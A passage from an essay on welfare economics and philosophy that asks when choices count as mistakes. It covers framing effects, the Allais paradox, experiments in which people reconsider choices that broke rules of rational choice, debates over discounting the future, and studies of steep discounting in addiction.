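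These views no longer agree when a choice depends on wording or display. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, drawn sometimes as two chance events in a row and sometimes as one. A 50 per cent chance followed by another 50 per cent chance is the same as a single 25 per cent chance, so both drawings describe the same investments, but students chose differently about 26 per cent of the time. A purifier would want to remove the effect of the drawing. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the investments unranked for those students unless one of the drawings had misled them. Sobel's defence of idealisation supports a correction only if one drawing gives a more accurate impression than the other.

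Passing states such as hunger are harder still to classify. In a 1998 field experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. They independently set the time of choosing and the time of delivery to either just after lunch or late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Whatever the delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon. Infante and colleagues explain that hungry people pay more attention to whatever would satisfy hunger and imagine future hunger more vividly.

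Harsanyi would count the choice that a worker makes in the right state of mind, which may not be the well-fed one. If the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, a hungry worker may have a better idea of what eating it will be like. On Lin's view, what matters is how the worker will feel about the snack when it comes, so a choice doesn't count for more just because the worker was hungry or well fed when making it. Asking workers how satisfied each snack would make them has the same problem, because their answers also depend on what they are paying attention to.

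Corrections to attitudes to risk are the most disputed. In one version of the retirement study, students could choose between $100,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000. The gamble pays $111,000 on average, but expected utility theory allows a student to prefer the certain income, since an extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has plenty. It doesn't allow the student to give extra weight to certainty itself. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would correct a patient's preferences for that extra weight, while Thoma thinks the correction replaces the patient's attitude with the economist's. Full information doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the patient can know the odds exactly and still dislike them.

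### Misdescriptions, irrelevant influences and broken axioms

The simplest test for a mistake is whether the choice rests on a wrong description of the options. This test gives the right answer about the almond cake, but it detects no mistake in the snack experiment, because the workers knew what apples and Mars bars are like and could predict when they would be hungry. Infante and colleagues still find it implausible that the time of day when people choose gives them a good reason to want a different snack a week later, so the test may miss some mistakes.

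We could ask instead whether a choice shifts with something the person considers irrelevant. This works for a student who agrees that two drawings show the same investments and wants to choose the same way in both. It fails for a shopper who takes whichever of two identical tins is nearer, because the shopper considers position irrelevant but makes no mistake in letting it decide. Similarly, when students in the retirement study declined to reconcile two conflicting choices, about a quarter of the time they explained that some of the options were equally good to them. Even when there is a mistake, the shift doesn't show which choice was mistaken, as with the present-biased smoker.

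Axioms of rational choice seem to offer a more precise test. Breaking transitivity, for example, is a good sign of error, because it can lead a person to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. But some choices fail this test even though some people defend them after long thought. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais.

### The Allais paradox

The version below is from Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory Allais was attacking. Each gamble pays according to a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4.

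| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1, which makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4, because a 10 per cent chance is nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. No expected utility maximiser can strictly prefer both. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write u(500) and u(2500) for the utilities of the two prizes in thousands of dollars. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

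u(500) > 0.1 × u(2500) + 0.89 × u(500)

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(500) > 0.1 × u(2500). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means exactly the reverse.

Savage's sure-thing principle holds that if two gambles pay the same on some tickets, those tickets should not affect the choice between them. The two choices become identical when the last column of the table is covered, so a person who follows the principle chooses either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4. When Allais put such problems to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage broke his own principle. He later reversed his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden reconstruct the reasoning that convinced him and defend it against the philosopher John Broome's doubts about whether people can reason their way into meeting the requirements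 of rationality. Even if Savage could coherently correct himself, that doesn't show that people who keep their original choices are wrong.

They can answer that the last column does matter. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing Gamble 2 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone who draws it after choosing Gamble 4 would probably have won nothing anyway. If the extra disappointment in the first case is part of the outcome, then getting nothing from Gamble 2 is a different outcome from getting nothing from Gamble 4, and the choices break no axiom. So the axiom test depends on what the economist allows people to care about. It also can't show whether the mistake was choosing Gamble 1 or choosing Gamble 4.

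Regret gives people a reason to violate even dominance, the rule against choosing a plainly worse gamble. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes two gambles that each have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. The first is better because it also has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9, compared with 38 per cent for the second. But one random number determines both payouts, and 20 per cent of the time the first gamble pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. In a 1992 experiment with similar gambles for smaller sums, 42 per cent of 90 subjects chose the worse one.

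### Asking people to reconsider

If people disown a choice on reflection, as Savage did, that seems better evidence of a mistake than the fact that the choice broke an economist's axiom. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 subjects problems like Allais's. Subjects who broke the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument against it. When the subjects chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

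The sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical, but as Herweg and colleagues note, later researchers found much the same with larger samples and real payments. In one of these experiments, with 147 subjects, about 41 per cent broke the principle before reading an argument and about the same share broke it afterwards, but many individuals switched. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to obeying the principle, and of the 87 who read Allais's, 31 switched to breaking it. So reflection can lead people to disown choices that obey the principle as well as choices that break it.

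The timing of reflection also matters. Benjamin and colleagues warn that people may revise a choice because a temptation has come closer. A present-biased smoker who reconsiders with a cigarette in hand will reject the plan to abstain.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people want their own choices to be consistent. They showed 110 people, mostly students, pictures of general rules for choosing between gambles and asked whether they wanted to have each rule applied for them or to choose for themselves. About 85 per cent adopted each of six standard rules. Only about 10 per cent adopted rules with the opposite meaning, such as choosing C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C. The subjects then chose among gambles that had often produced violations in earlier experiments. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, no less often than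 those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices on one screen, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

Subjects' choices between gambles conflicted with a standard rule in 468 cases. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of these cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. These rates varied widely by rule.

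| Rule | Changed gambles | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: ignore whatever two gambles share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: if you prefer A to B, prefer A mixed with C to B mixed with C in the same proportions | 34% | 16% | 47% |
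| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Allais's choices break independence, specifically branch independence, and there were only 22 conflicts involving that axiom. In an online version with 500 people, those who had adopted independence changed their gambles to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts, but those who had adopted its opposite changed their gambles to fit the opposite just as often. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their gambles as to drop independence. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either, which is some evidence against the idea that careful thought leads people to the axiom.

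Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data by comparing each rule with its opposite. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which they found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes. They confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complex rules even when someone points them out.

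Benjamin and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by breaking independence into six small steps that students could grasp without a lecture. Of the 596 students in the study, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. These students committed 22.4 per cent of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4 per cent at the end. Their intransitive choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of those possible. The one exception was that some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had already turned down a safe income to reach that choice, and this was about as common at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the start (13.9 per cent). The researchers think anticipated regret may be one reason.

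Regret was also central to the experiment by Herweg and colleagues. They dropped the opposite rules, displayed the gambles so that subjects could see what they might regret, and let subjects revise every choice related to a rule, whether or not it conflicted with the rule. They called a violation a mistake if the subject removed it and ended up endorsing the rule, and intentional if the subject kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity, one of the two rules that held up in the reanalysis by Bayle and colleagues.

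The choice of gambles may explain the disagreement, since Herweg and colleagues picked ones where regret gives people a reason to break the rule. People seem to disown a violation more readily when they can find no reason for it. The experiment with 147 subjects fits this explanation. Some subjects broke the sure-thing principle in the direction opposite to Allais's, which no known argument supports. After reading Savage's argument, 16 of them switched to following the principle, while only 2 people switched the other way.

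### Pressure from the experimenter

Telling subjects that two of their choices differ hints that the choices should match. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rules to check that subjects weren't just accepting whatever they saw, and mostly they weren't. However, Herweg and colleagues suspect that these absurd rules made the standard ones look more attractive than they would have alone.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already matched. Students revised these 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for conflicting pairs, which rules out that they changed their answers whenever someone asked. Pressure to be consistent could still explain the difference, because a matching pair contains no hint that anything is wrong. The exception involving the safe income is better evidence against that explanation, because students saw the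 same kind of screen for those conflicts, and general pressure to be consistent should have reduced them too. Pressure may explain some of the revisions, but probably not most.

Even sincere revisions don't show that people had the revised preference all along. When students changed a choice, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, but 38 per cent of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. If reconsidering uncovered settled preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should agree much more closely than their initial ones, but among students who faced the same sums both times, agreement rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. This is a problem for economists who say they are recovering what the person really wanted, though it need not be one for someone who cares only whether a preference is well informed.

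### Whether full information is a neutral standard

The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden object that the "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" in Sunstein and Thaler's test for a mistake are normative. If they are right, an economist who applies the test must decide which facts and ways of thinking ought to count before predicting what someone would do.

A worker in the snack experiment could know the calories in a Mars bar, its taste and what hunger feels like at five o'clock, but these facts would not determine how much attention each deserves. Unlimited cognition has a similar problem to full information. To predict what a perfect reasoner would choose in Allais's problems, we first have to decide whether a perfect reasoner obeys the sure-thing principle, which Savage and Allais disagreed about.

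The best reply is to drop the idea of a perfect reasoner and correct one thing at a time. Telling the woman about the almonds relies on the normative assumption that a true belief is better than a false one for deciding whether to eat the cake, but she already accepts that assumption, as does anyone who reads the label before eating. The same is true of the precautions in Sobel's ice-cream test. This reply works for false beliefs and most slips of reasoning, but not for attitudes to risk, because Savage and Allais could agree on every fact and every calculation and still disagree about Gamble 4.

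### What evidence would settle each correction

False beliefs are the easiest to test, because we can tell the person the truth and see whether the choice changes. To test for a slip of reasoning, we can show people the steps and then give them a new problem without help. Students who returned for a second session of the retirement study made fewer inconsistent choices at its start than they had at the start of the first, even when the sums of money were different. They had evidently learned something and were not just remembering their old answers.

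To test an effect of display, researchers could ask people beforehand whether the display should matter, show half of them one version first and half the other, and then let everyone compare the two. If both groups settle on the same choice, that is good evidence that it is what they want. If each group sticks with its first answer, the economist has no reason to prefer either answer and should report a range.

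For hunger or anger, the useful evidence is how well people predict their later feelings when they are in that state and when they are not. Researchers could ask the workers in Read and van Leeuwen's study, while they eat and again the next day, whether they would rather have had the other snack. The answers would show whether hungry or well-fed people forecast better. They would not settle what to do about workers who are glad of their choice while eating but regret it afterwards. A smoker's craving raises the same difficulty.

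Attitudes to risk involve no factual claim about the options that a person could get wrong, so the best available evidence is a judgement that lasts. People would need to hear both Savage's argument and Allais's, in either order, and give the same answer weeks later. If a patient did this and still preferred living with a chronic condition to an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success, the physician would have a strong reason not to operate, even if most other patients came to agree with Savage.

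## Whether caring less about the future is a mistake

Attitudes to time raise the same difficulty as attitudes to risk. Either smoker in the earlier example could agree with a doctor about every fact about the illness and still multiply its harm by 0.6. Critics who call this a mistake may mean that it is irrational to discount at all, to discount steeply, or to discount inconsistently. An argument against all discounting would count against both smokers, but an argument against inconsistent discounting would count only against the present-biased one.

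The dispute is about pure discounting, which means caring less about a pleasure or pain only because it is further off. Frederick and colleagues call this time preference. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) sets aside cases like a voucher for dinner in a year, which may be worth less than dinner tonight because the restaurant might close before then.

### Equal concern for every part of a life

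Philosophers who think pure discounting is irrational call their view temporal neutrality. Sidgwick held that it is unreasonable to care more about one moment of experience than another merely because it comes earlier or later, and Rawls said nearly the same. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, finds the idea in Adam Smith, whose impartial spectator sees a person's present and future from nearly the same distance. David Brink's version lets timing matter when it affects the value of a whole life, so a neutralist can prefer a life that goes from rags to riches over one that goes from riches to rags.

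The steadily impatient smoker knows that the harm is 15 units, so the smoker's discounting does not rest on a false belief about its size. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates suggests a different explanation of discounting, that near pleasures seem larger than distant ones just as near objects do. If that were so, discounting would be a mistake about size, and almost everyone would want to correct it.

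Neutralists argue that this smoker is mistaken too, mainly on the grounds that timing is arbitrary. Podgorski sets out the argument, following the philosopher Meghan Sullivan in calling a difference arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer either option. The argument is that a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, and whether a pain comes next week or next year is an arbitrary difference. A rational person therefore doesn't prefer the later pain just because it is later.

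Parfit supported this with the example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In Podgorski's variant, Garfield hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday than with anaesthetic on Monday, even though pain feels the same on both days. Neutralists ask why, if it is absurd to accept more pain because of the day of the week, it should be sensible to accept more because it is years away.

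The argument doesn't count against ordinary tastes. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla usually enjoys it more, which is a reason to choose it. The smoker has no similar reason to prefer getting pleasure early, because the 10 units already include all the enjoyment the cigarette gives.

### Preferences without reasons

David Hume denied that preferences need reasons. He thought it no more contrary to reason "to prefer even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater" than the reverse. A follower of Hume can still criticise a preference that rests on a false belief, or a set of preferences that conflict. Sullivan treats the ban on arbitrary preferences as a basic requirement of consistency, but Podgorski disagrees. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason need not have conflicting preferences.

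Neutralists could argue instead that discounters act against their own interests. The steadily impatient smoker gives up 15 units for 10, which looks imprudent. But people also give up some of their own good for their children or for art, and we don't usually call them irrational. So a neutralist has to explain why people may rationally care about art as well as their own good, but not about timing. Podgorski thinks the explanation would have to be that timing is arbitrary, in which case the appeal to prudence adds nothing to the earlier argument.

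The argument is especially awkward for subjectivists about welfare. Suppose Garfield knows all the facts, has thought about them carefully, and still minds pain more on Mondays. If what is good for him is what he would want with full information, then pain on a Monday is worse for him, and he has a reason to avoid it. The steadily impatient smoker can defend the cigarette in the same way. The claim that timing is arbitrary is therefore easiest to defend for people who think some things are good for us whatever we want.

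### A future self who is less like me

Another way to defend discounting is to accept that it needs a reason and try to give one. Parfit, Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew have suggested that how much we should care about a future self depends on how closely we are connected to it by memories, beliefs, values and intentions. These connections tend to weaken over time, so a twenty-year-old smoker might reasonably care less about themselves at sixty, when few of these connections will remain.

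Podgorski tests this with a man called Jekyll, who will take a pill next week that removes his memories and changes his personality for a day. He also needs a painful operation, which will last one hour if he has it the day before the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak connections justified caring less, Jekyll would have a strong reason to choose the two-hour operation, but he should surely choose the shorter one. People's values and projects change as they age, but they mostly still want to avoid pain, so the suggestion is least convincing for harms like the smoker's illness.

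Arif Ahmed gives a different argument against the same defence in *Rationality and Future Discounting*. If some connections weaken quickly and others slowly, a person who discounts in line with them won't do so at a constant rate. Ahmed thinks that other people could exploit such a person, and that the best justification of discounting therefore supports only an irrational form of it.

### What a reversal can cost

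The standard argument against inconsistent discounting is that it leaves people open to exploitation. Today, a naive present-biased smoker sees tomorrow's cigarette as a net loss of 3, so they could be persuaded to give up 2 units of pleasure for a trader to take it away. Tomorrow the smoker will value the cigarette's pleasure at 10 and the resulting illness at only 9, so they could be persuaded to give up another half a unit to get it back. The smoker ends up with the same cigarette and the same illness, and has lost 2.5 units. Any discounter may end up with less lifetime pleasure than they could have had, but this smoker has also done worse by their own standards, because both today and tomorrow they would prefer to have refused both trades.

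The steadily impatient smoker wants the cigarette at both times, so he would never pay to give it up. Garfield wouldn't pay to reverse his choice either, because he dislikes a given Monday equally whenever he thinks about it.

People can also defeat their own plans without a trader. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, repeat an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February, most of us would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, we put it off until 15 April and work the extra hour.

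However, anyone whose preferences change can lose money in this way. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday might pay to swap an orange for an apple and then pay to swap back. We don't think people are irrational for caring about their careers at twenty-five and their families at forty, though a trader could also profit from that change. Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden add that the victim never controls both trades at once. A sophisticated smoker would foresee the second trade and refuse the first.

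Podgorski looks for a difference between discounting and these other changes. A careerist can regard their later devotion to family as going soft, but a present-biased smoker can't dismiss tomorrow's choice as a change of outlook, because they already favour whatever is immediate. It would be odd for them to have this attitude now and reject it in their future self. Podgorski admits it isn't clear what sort of endorsement this argument needs. Present-biased people can sensibly want their future selves to be more patient, since that would serve what they want now.

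### Why the plan should overrule the act

If a reversal is a mistake, we still have to decide whether the smoker's mistake was planning to abstain or smoking. O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion favours the plan. In their 1999 paper, they imagine an earlier period in which the person has no decision to make, and judge every later choice by the preferences the person would have then, so the criterion sets β to 1.

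The economists Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo object that a conflict between long-run and short-run preferences doesn't show which is mistaken. People may give in too easily when they act, but they may also be too strict when they plan. A smoker who resolves to abstain tomorrow is no more patient today, since β is the same on both days, and may be enjoying some other immediate pleasure while making the resolution.

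The best answer to Whitman and Rizzo is that the planner is impartial between the cigarette and the illness, while the smoker with a cigarette in hand favours whichever is present. Callender describes neutralists as siding with the whole person against the momentary self. But this answer assumes that favouring the present is a mistake, which is close to what neutralists were trying to prove. Someone who fully accepts the neutralists' argument should also object to steady discounting (δ) and tell the steadily impatient smoker to abstain.

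Callender identifies a weaker kind of neutrality that would allow a steady discount. It lets the length of a delay matter, but not where "now" falls. Exponential discounters meet this standard and hyperbolic discounters don't. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 a day who hates cleaning gutters minds doing it today twice as much as doing it tomorrow, but hardly distinguishes day 365 from day 366 until day 365 arrives.

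This could explain why economists correct β and leave δ alone, but Callender doesn't think the position is stable. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2018), he gives what he considers the best case for exponential discounting, which assumes that rational people don't discount arbitrarily and argues that non-exponential discounters end up worse off. He finds this case deeply flawed and concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational. Smartt (2021) thinks Callender hasn't given enough reason to reject the ban on arbitrary preferences. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees that anyone who permits discounting should also permit non-exponential discounting, but thinks people shouldn't discount at all.

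This makes the economists' middle position look weak. If we may not favour the present without a reason, it is hard to see why we may favour next year over the year after. Appealing to how steeply people discount doesn't help. A neutralist thinks steep discounting is the same mistake as mild discounting, only larger, and someone who permits pure discounting would have to say at what rate it becomes irrational. The exploitation argument doesn't identify such a rate, since a trader can't exploit a steady discounter, however impatient they are.

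How firmly people side with their own plans is also unclear. Ericson and Laibson list it as an open question why people will usually pay so little to restrict their future choices, even in experiments designed to measure this. Naivety is one possible explanation. Their open questions also include which welfare standard to use for decisions over time.

### Foreseeing what one will do

*In What Sense Are Addicts Irrational?* (2006), by the psychologist Howard Rachlin, argues that rational people predict their own future behaviour and act on those predictions to get the most reinforcement, or reward, in the long run. In Rachlin's view, addicts are irrational to the extent that they don't do this, and neither the shape nor the steepness of their discount curves makes them irrational. He also rejects the idea that consistency, in the economist's sense, makes a person rational.

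So two smokers with the same β can differ in rationality. The naive one keeps expecting to abstain tomorrow, while the sophisticated one expects to smoke and so flushes the cigarettes down the toilet. Similarly, we tend to criticise people less for being tempted than for repeatedly exposing themselves to the same temptation.

Rachlin's account is less clear about the steadily impatient smoker, who predicts tomorrow's smoking perfectly. If "the most reinforcement in the long run" means the largest undiscounted total, this smoker fails Rachlin's standard, because 15 is more than 10. But then Rachlin has brought back temporal neutrality as a standard of success. If later reinforcement may count for less, the smoker meets the standard.

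### Discounting that comes from doubt

All of this assumes we know how much a person discounts for time alone. But a person may choose 50 now over 100 in 30 days only because they doubt the 100 will arrive. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that such doubt can produce exactly the hyperbolic curve.

Suppose something might destroy a promised reward at any moment, with a constant chance λ per day. λ is called the hazard rate. The chance that the reward is still there after D days is e^(−λD), so someone who knew λ and had no time preference would discount exponentially. Now suppose they don't know λ. They think low hazards are likelier than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k. To find the overall chance that the reward survives, they average over all the hazards it might face:

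S(D) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ

Combining the exponents gives

S(D) = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(D + 1/k)) dλ

The integral of e^(−aλ) from zero to infinity is 1/a, and here a is D + 1/k, so

S(D) = (1/k) × 1/(D + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kD)

This is the hyperbolic formula, even though the person doesn't care about delay itself. Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that a deal still in place after 80 months probably faces a low hazard, so it will probably last to 100 months.

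With k = 0.05 a day, this person makes the same choices as the hyperbolic discounter described at the start. They take 50 now over 100 in 30 days, but wait for the 100 if both are delayed by another 60 days.

The two behave differently as time passes, however. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that, in Sozou's model, people become more patient if the reward doesn't disappear. After 60 days with both offers still open, the person has learned that the hazard is probably low, and their k has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0125. The 100 in 30 days is now worth about 73 to them, so they keep waiting, whereas the hyperbolic discounter switches to the 50. A one-day survey about various delays can't tell the two apart, so researchers would have to follow people over time. Sozou's model also can't explain why the present-biased smoker makes a plan and then breaks it.

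Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will come. A blackbird, for example, might be able to watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are more nourishing but will probably ripen later. At first the bird watches the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass and they don't ripen, that chance shrinks, and the bird does better to switch to the raspberries, which are due sooner. Evolution could have given animals and people urges that work well when timing is uncertain but mislead them when the dates are fixed, and the smoker's urge may be one of these.

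Distrust of the person promising a reward can have a similar effect to Sozou's hazard. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that when people don't find a promise of payment credible, their effective discount rate falls as the wait gets longer. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* concludes that steep discounting, if it comes only from wariness of risk, is a kind of forward-looking caution and not a failure of self-control.

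### Discounting that comes from difficult sums

Even people who trust the payer may find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth to them. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether this kind of difficulty could produce the hyperbolic pattern even when no payment was delayed.

They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $42 in 12 months, and immediate payments that "shrank" by 4 per cent a given number of times. For example, $42 shrunk 12 times pays $25.73. Valuing a shrunken payment requires much the same reasoning as discounting at a constant monthly rate, but it has a right answer that doesn't depend on how a person feels about time.

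People still produced the hyperbolic pattern. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. In the delay task, their choices implied a yearly discount rate that fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the shrinking task, the rate fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, 86 per cent as much. When the researchers fitted the β-δ formula to the shrinking task, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also got a β of 0.85, which an economist would normally read as present bias, even though nothing in the task was delayed.

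People who valued shrunken payments highly also tended to value delayed ones highly. The correlation was 0.34, which is strong for this field but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

In a further experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments and said how sure they were that each answer reflected what the payment was worth to them. They expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their answers, and when they faced the same problem twice, they answered differently 60 per cent of the time. Among choices with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the fall in impatience was only a tenth as large as among the rest, so Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the fall. That figure is less secure than the result for shrunken payments, because people who are sure of their answers may also differ from others in how they feel about waiting. But the researchers made the problems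 harder for another 302 people, by writing amounts or dates as arithmetic sums and allowing 25 seconds to answer, and this made choices more hyperbolic.

The experiments leave some present bias unexplained. To measure it more directly, Enke and colleagues compared choices between a payment now and one later with choices in which both payments were delayed by several more months. People were more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year, when neither payment was immediate. Their doubt about their answers didn't predict this effect, and the effect was reversed with shrunken payments. So people do seem to have some special concern for the present, but much less than the shape of the curve suggests.

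Enke and colleagues conclude that economists should treat hyperbolic choices about money as errors to reduce rather than preferences to respect. This is persuasive about the shape of the discount curve, but it doesn't show what a person's discount rate would be without the errors, because an experimenter can't look up the correct value of $42 in 12 months. Some people may still welcome help, since Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

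### Money and pleasure

Most of these choices were about money, and the delayed payments in the main comparison were imaginary. Frank Ramsey noted in 1928 that someone who can borrow and lend freely should discount money at the interest rate, however much they discount pleasure.

Enke and colleagues reduced this problem in one experiment by paying 500 people in food-delivery vouchers that were valid for only seven days. Doubt and inconsistency were again associated with hyperbolic choices. A meal voucher is closer to a pleasure than cash is, but still far from a cigarette. Someone holding a cigarette doesn't have to convert dollars and months into a single figure, so difficulty with sums may explain less of their behaviour. But a harm thirty years away is harder to weigh than a payment next year. Enke and colleagues think their results may extend to choices about consumption, although showing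 this would take new kinds of experiment.

### What might be a bias in a weight of 0.6

Suppose that a researcher overcame these problems and found that a smoker gives an illness ten years away a weight of 0.6. If the smoker correctly believes they have a 60 per cent chance of living long enough to suffer it, even a temporal neutralist has to compare 10 for the cigarette with 9 for the illness and allow the cigarette. If the smoker knows the chance is 80 per cent, the remaining factor of 0.75 is pure discounting. A neutralist would remove only that factor, compare 10 with 12, and tell the smoker to abstain.

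The views in this dispute would therefore correct different parts of the same number.

| View | False belief about the risk | Slip in weighing delays | Steady discount (δ) | Present bias (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal neutrality | Bias | Bias | Bias | Bias |
| Full information alone | Bias | Bias | Bias only if facts and vivid imagination remove it | Bias only if facts and vivid imagination remove it |
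| Purification by the long-run criterion | Bias | Bias | Taste | Bias |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Bias | Bias if the person misunderstood the options | Taste | Leaves the options unranked |

Rachlin would instead consider whether the smoker foresees smoking and acts on that prediction, which a discount rate cannot show. Heathwood would leave the 0.6 uncorrected because he does not use it when adding up satisfied and frustrated desires.

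## What experiments show about discounting in addiction

People addicted to tobacco, alcohol or heroin discount later rewards more steeply, on average, than other people do, and psychologists have looked for evidence of three possible explanations. A smoker who gives later harm a weight of 0.6 may have done so before starting to smoke, smoking may have made them less patient, or they may be this impatient only when they crave a cigarette.

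The case for correcting the smoker's preferences depends on which explanation is right. If steep discounting is a lasting trait, the smoker lacks more patient preferences of their own to go back to, so anyone who wants to correct the smoker has to show that such discounting is a mistake in general. If it is an effect of smoking, we can at least ask what the smoker wanted before they started. If it comes and goes with craving, the smoker may have both patient and impatient preferences on the same day, and somebody has to decide which should count.

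### Working out k from a list of choices

*Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin and money* (Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, 2002) used a typical version of the standard task. A person chooses between $1,000 in a year and a sum now. The immediate sum starts at $1,000 and falls over 27 choices to $1, and at some point the person switches to waiting. If they switch at about $500, then $1,000 in a year is worth about $500 to them today. The researchers repeat this for seven delays, from a week to 25 years, and find the k whose hyperbola best fits the seven answers. On that curve, a reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k, so this half-value delay is an easy way to read the result.

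The Monetary Choice Questionnaire is quicker. It has 27 fixed questions, each of which tests whether a person's k is above or below some value. For instance, anyone indifferent between $40 today and $60 in 50 days has a k of 0.01 a day, so a person who takes the $40 has a higher k. Their other answers narrow the range.

Madden, Bickel and Jacobs (1999), in *Discounting of delayed rewards in opioid-dependent outpatients*, found that the hyperbola fitted heroin-dependent people's choices better than an exponential curve. But people make all these choices on one day, so a high k is evidence that they discount money steeply, and only indirect evidence that they break resolutions as the present-biased smoker does.

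### How far addicted people differ from others

*Impulsive and self-control choices in opioid-dependent patients and non-drug-using control participants* (Madden, Petry and colleagues, 1997) compared opioid-dependent patients with people of similar age, gender, education and IQ who did not use drugs. The patients discounted an imaginary $1,000 more steeply, and heroin more steeply still. *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999) compared 56 heroin users with 60 controls of similar age. Participants had a one-in-six chance of actually being paid a reward they had chosen. The heroin users' discount rates were, on average, twice those of the controls.

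In *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior*, MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues (2011) pooled 64 such comparisons from 46 studies with 56,013 participants. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Across all 64 comparisons, d was only 0.15. But most of the participants came from a few large surveys that asked one to three questions about discounting. Without those surveys, 57 comparisons and 3,329 people remained, and d rose to 0.58. It was 0.61 for people with a clinical level of addiction and 0.45 for others, such as heavy drinkers without a diagnosis.

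The larger figure is probably more accurate, because a single question measures discounting poorly, which makes any real difference look smaller. It may still be somewhat too high, since MacKillop and colleagues found signs that small studies that found no effect had gone unpublished.

Even with a d of 0.58, the two groups overlap a great deal. If discounting follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen addicted person will discount more steeply than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues (2017), in *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior*, pooled studies that treated addiction as a matter of degree and found a correlation of 0.14 between discounting and addiction, which explains about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation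 was stronger with the severity of people's problems than with how much or how often they used the drug.

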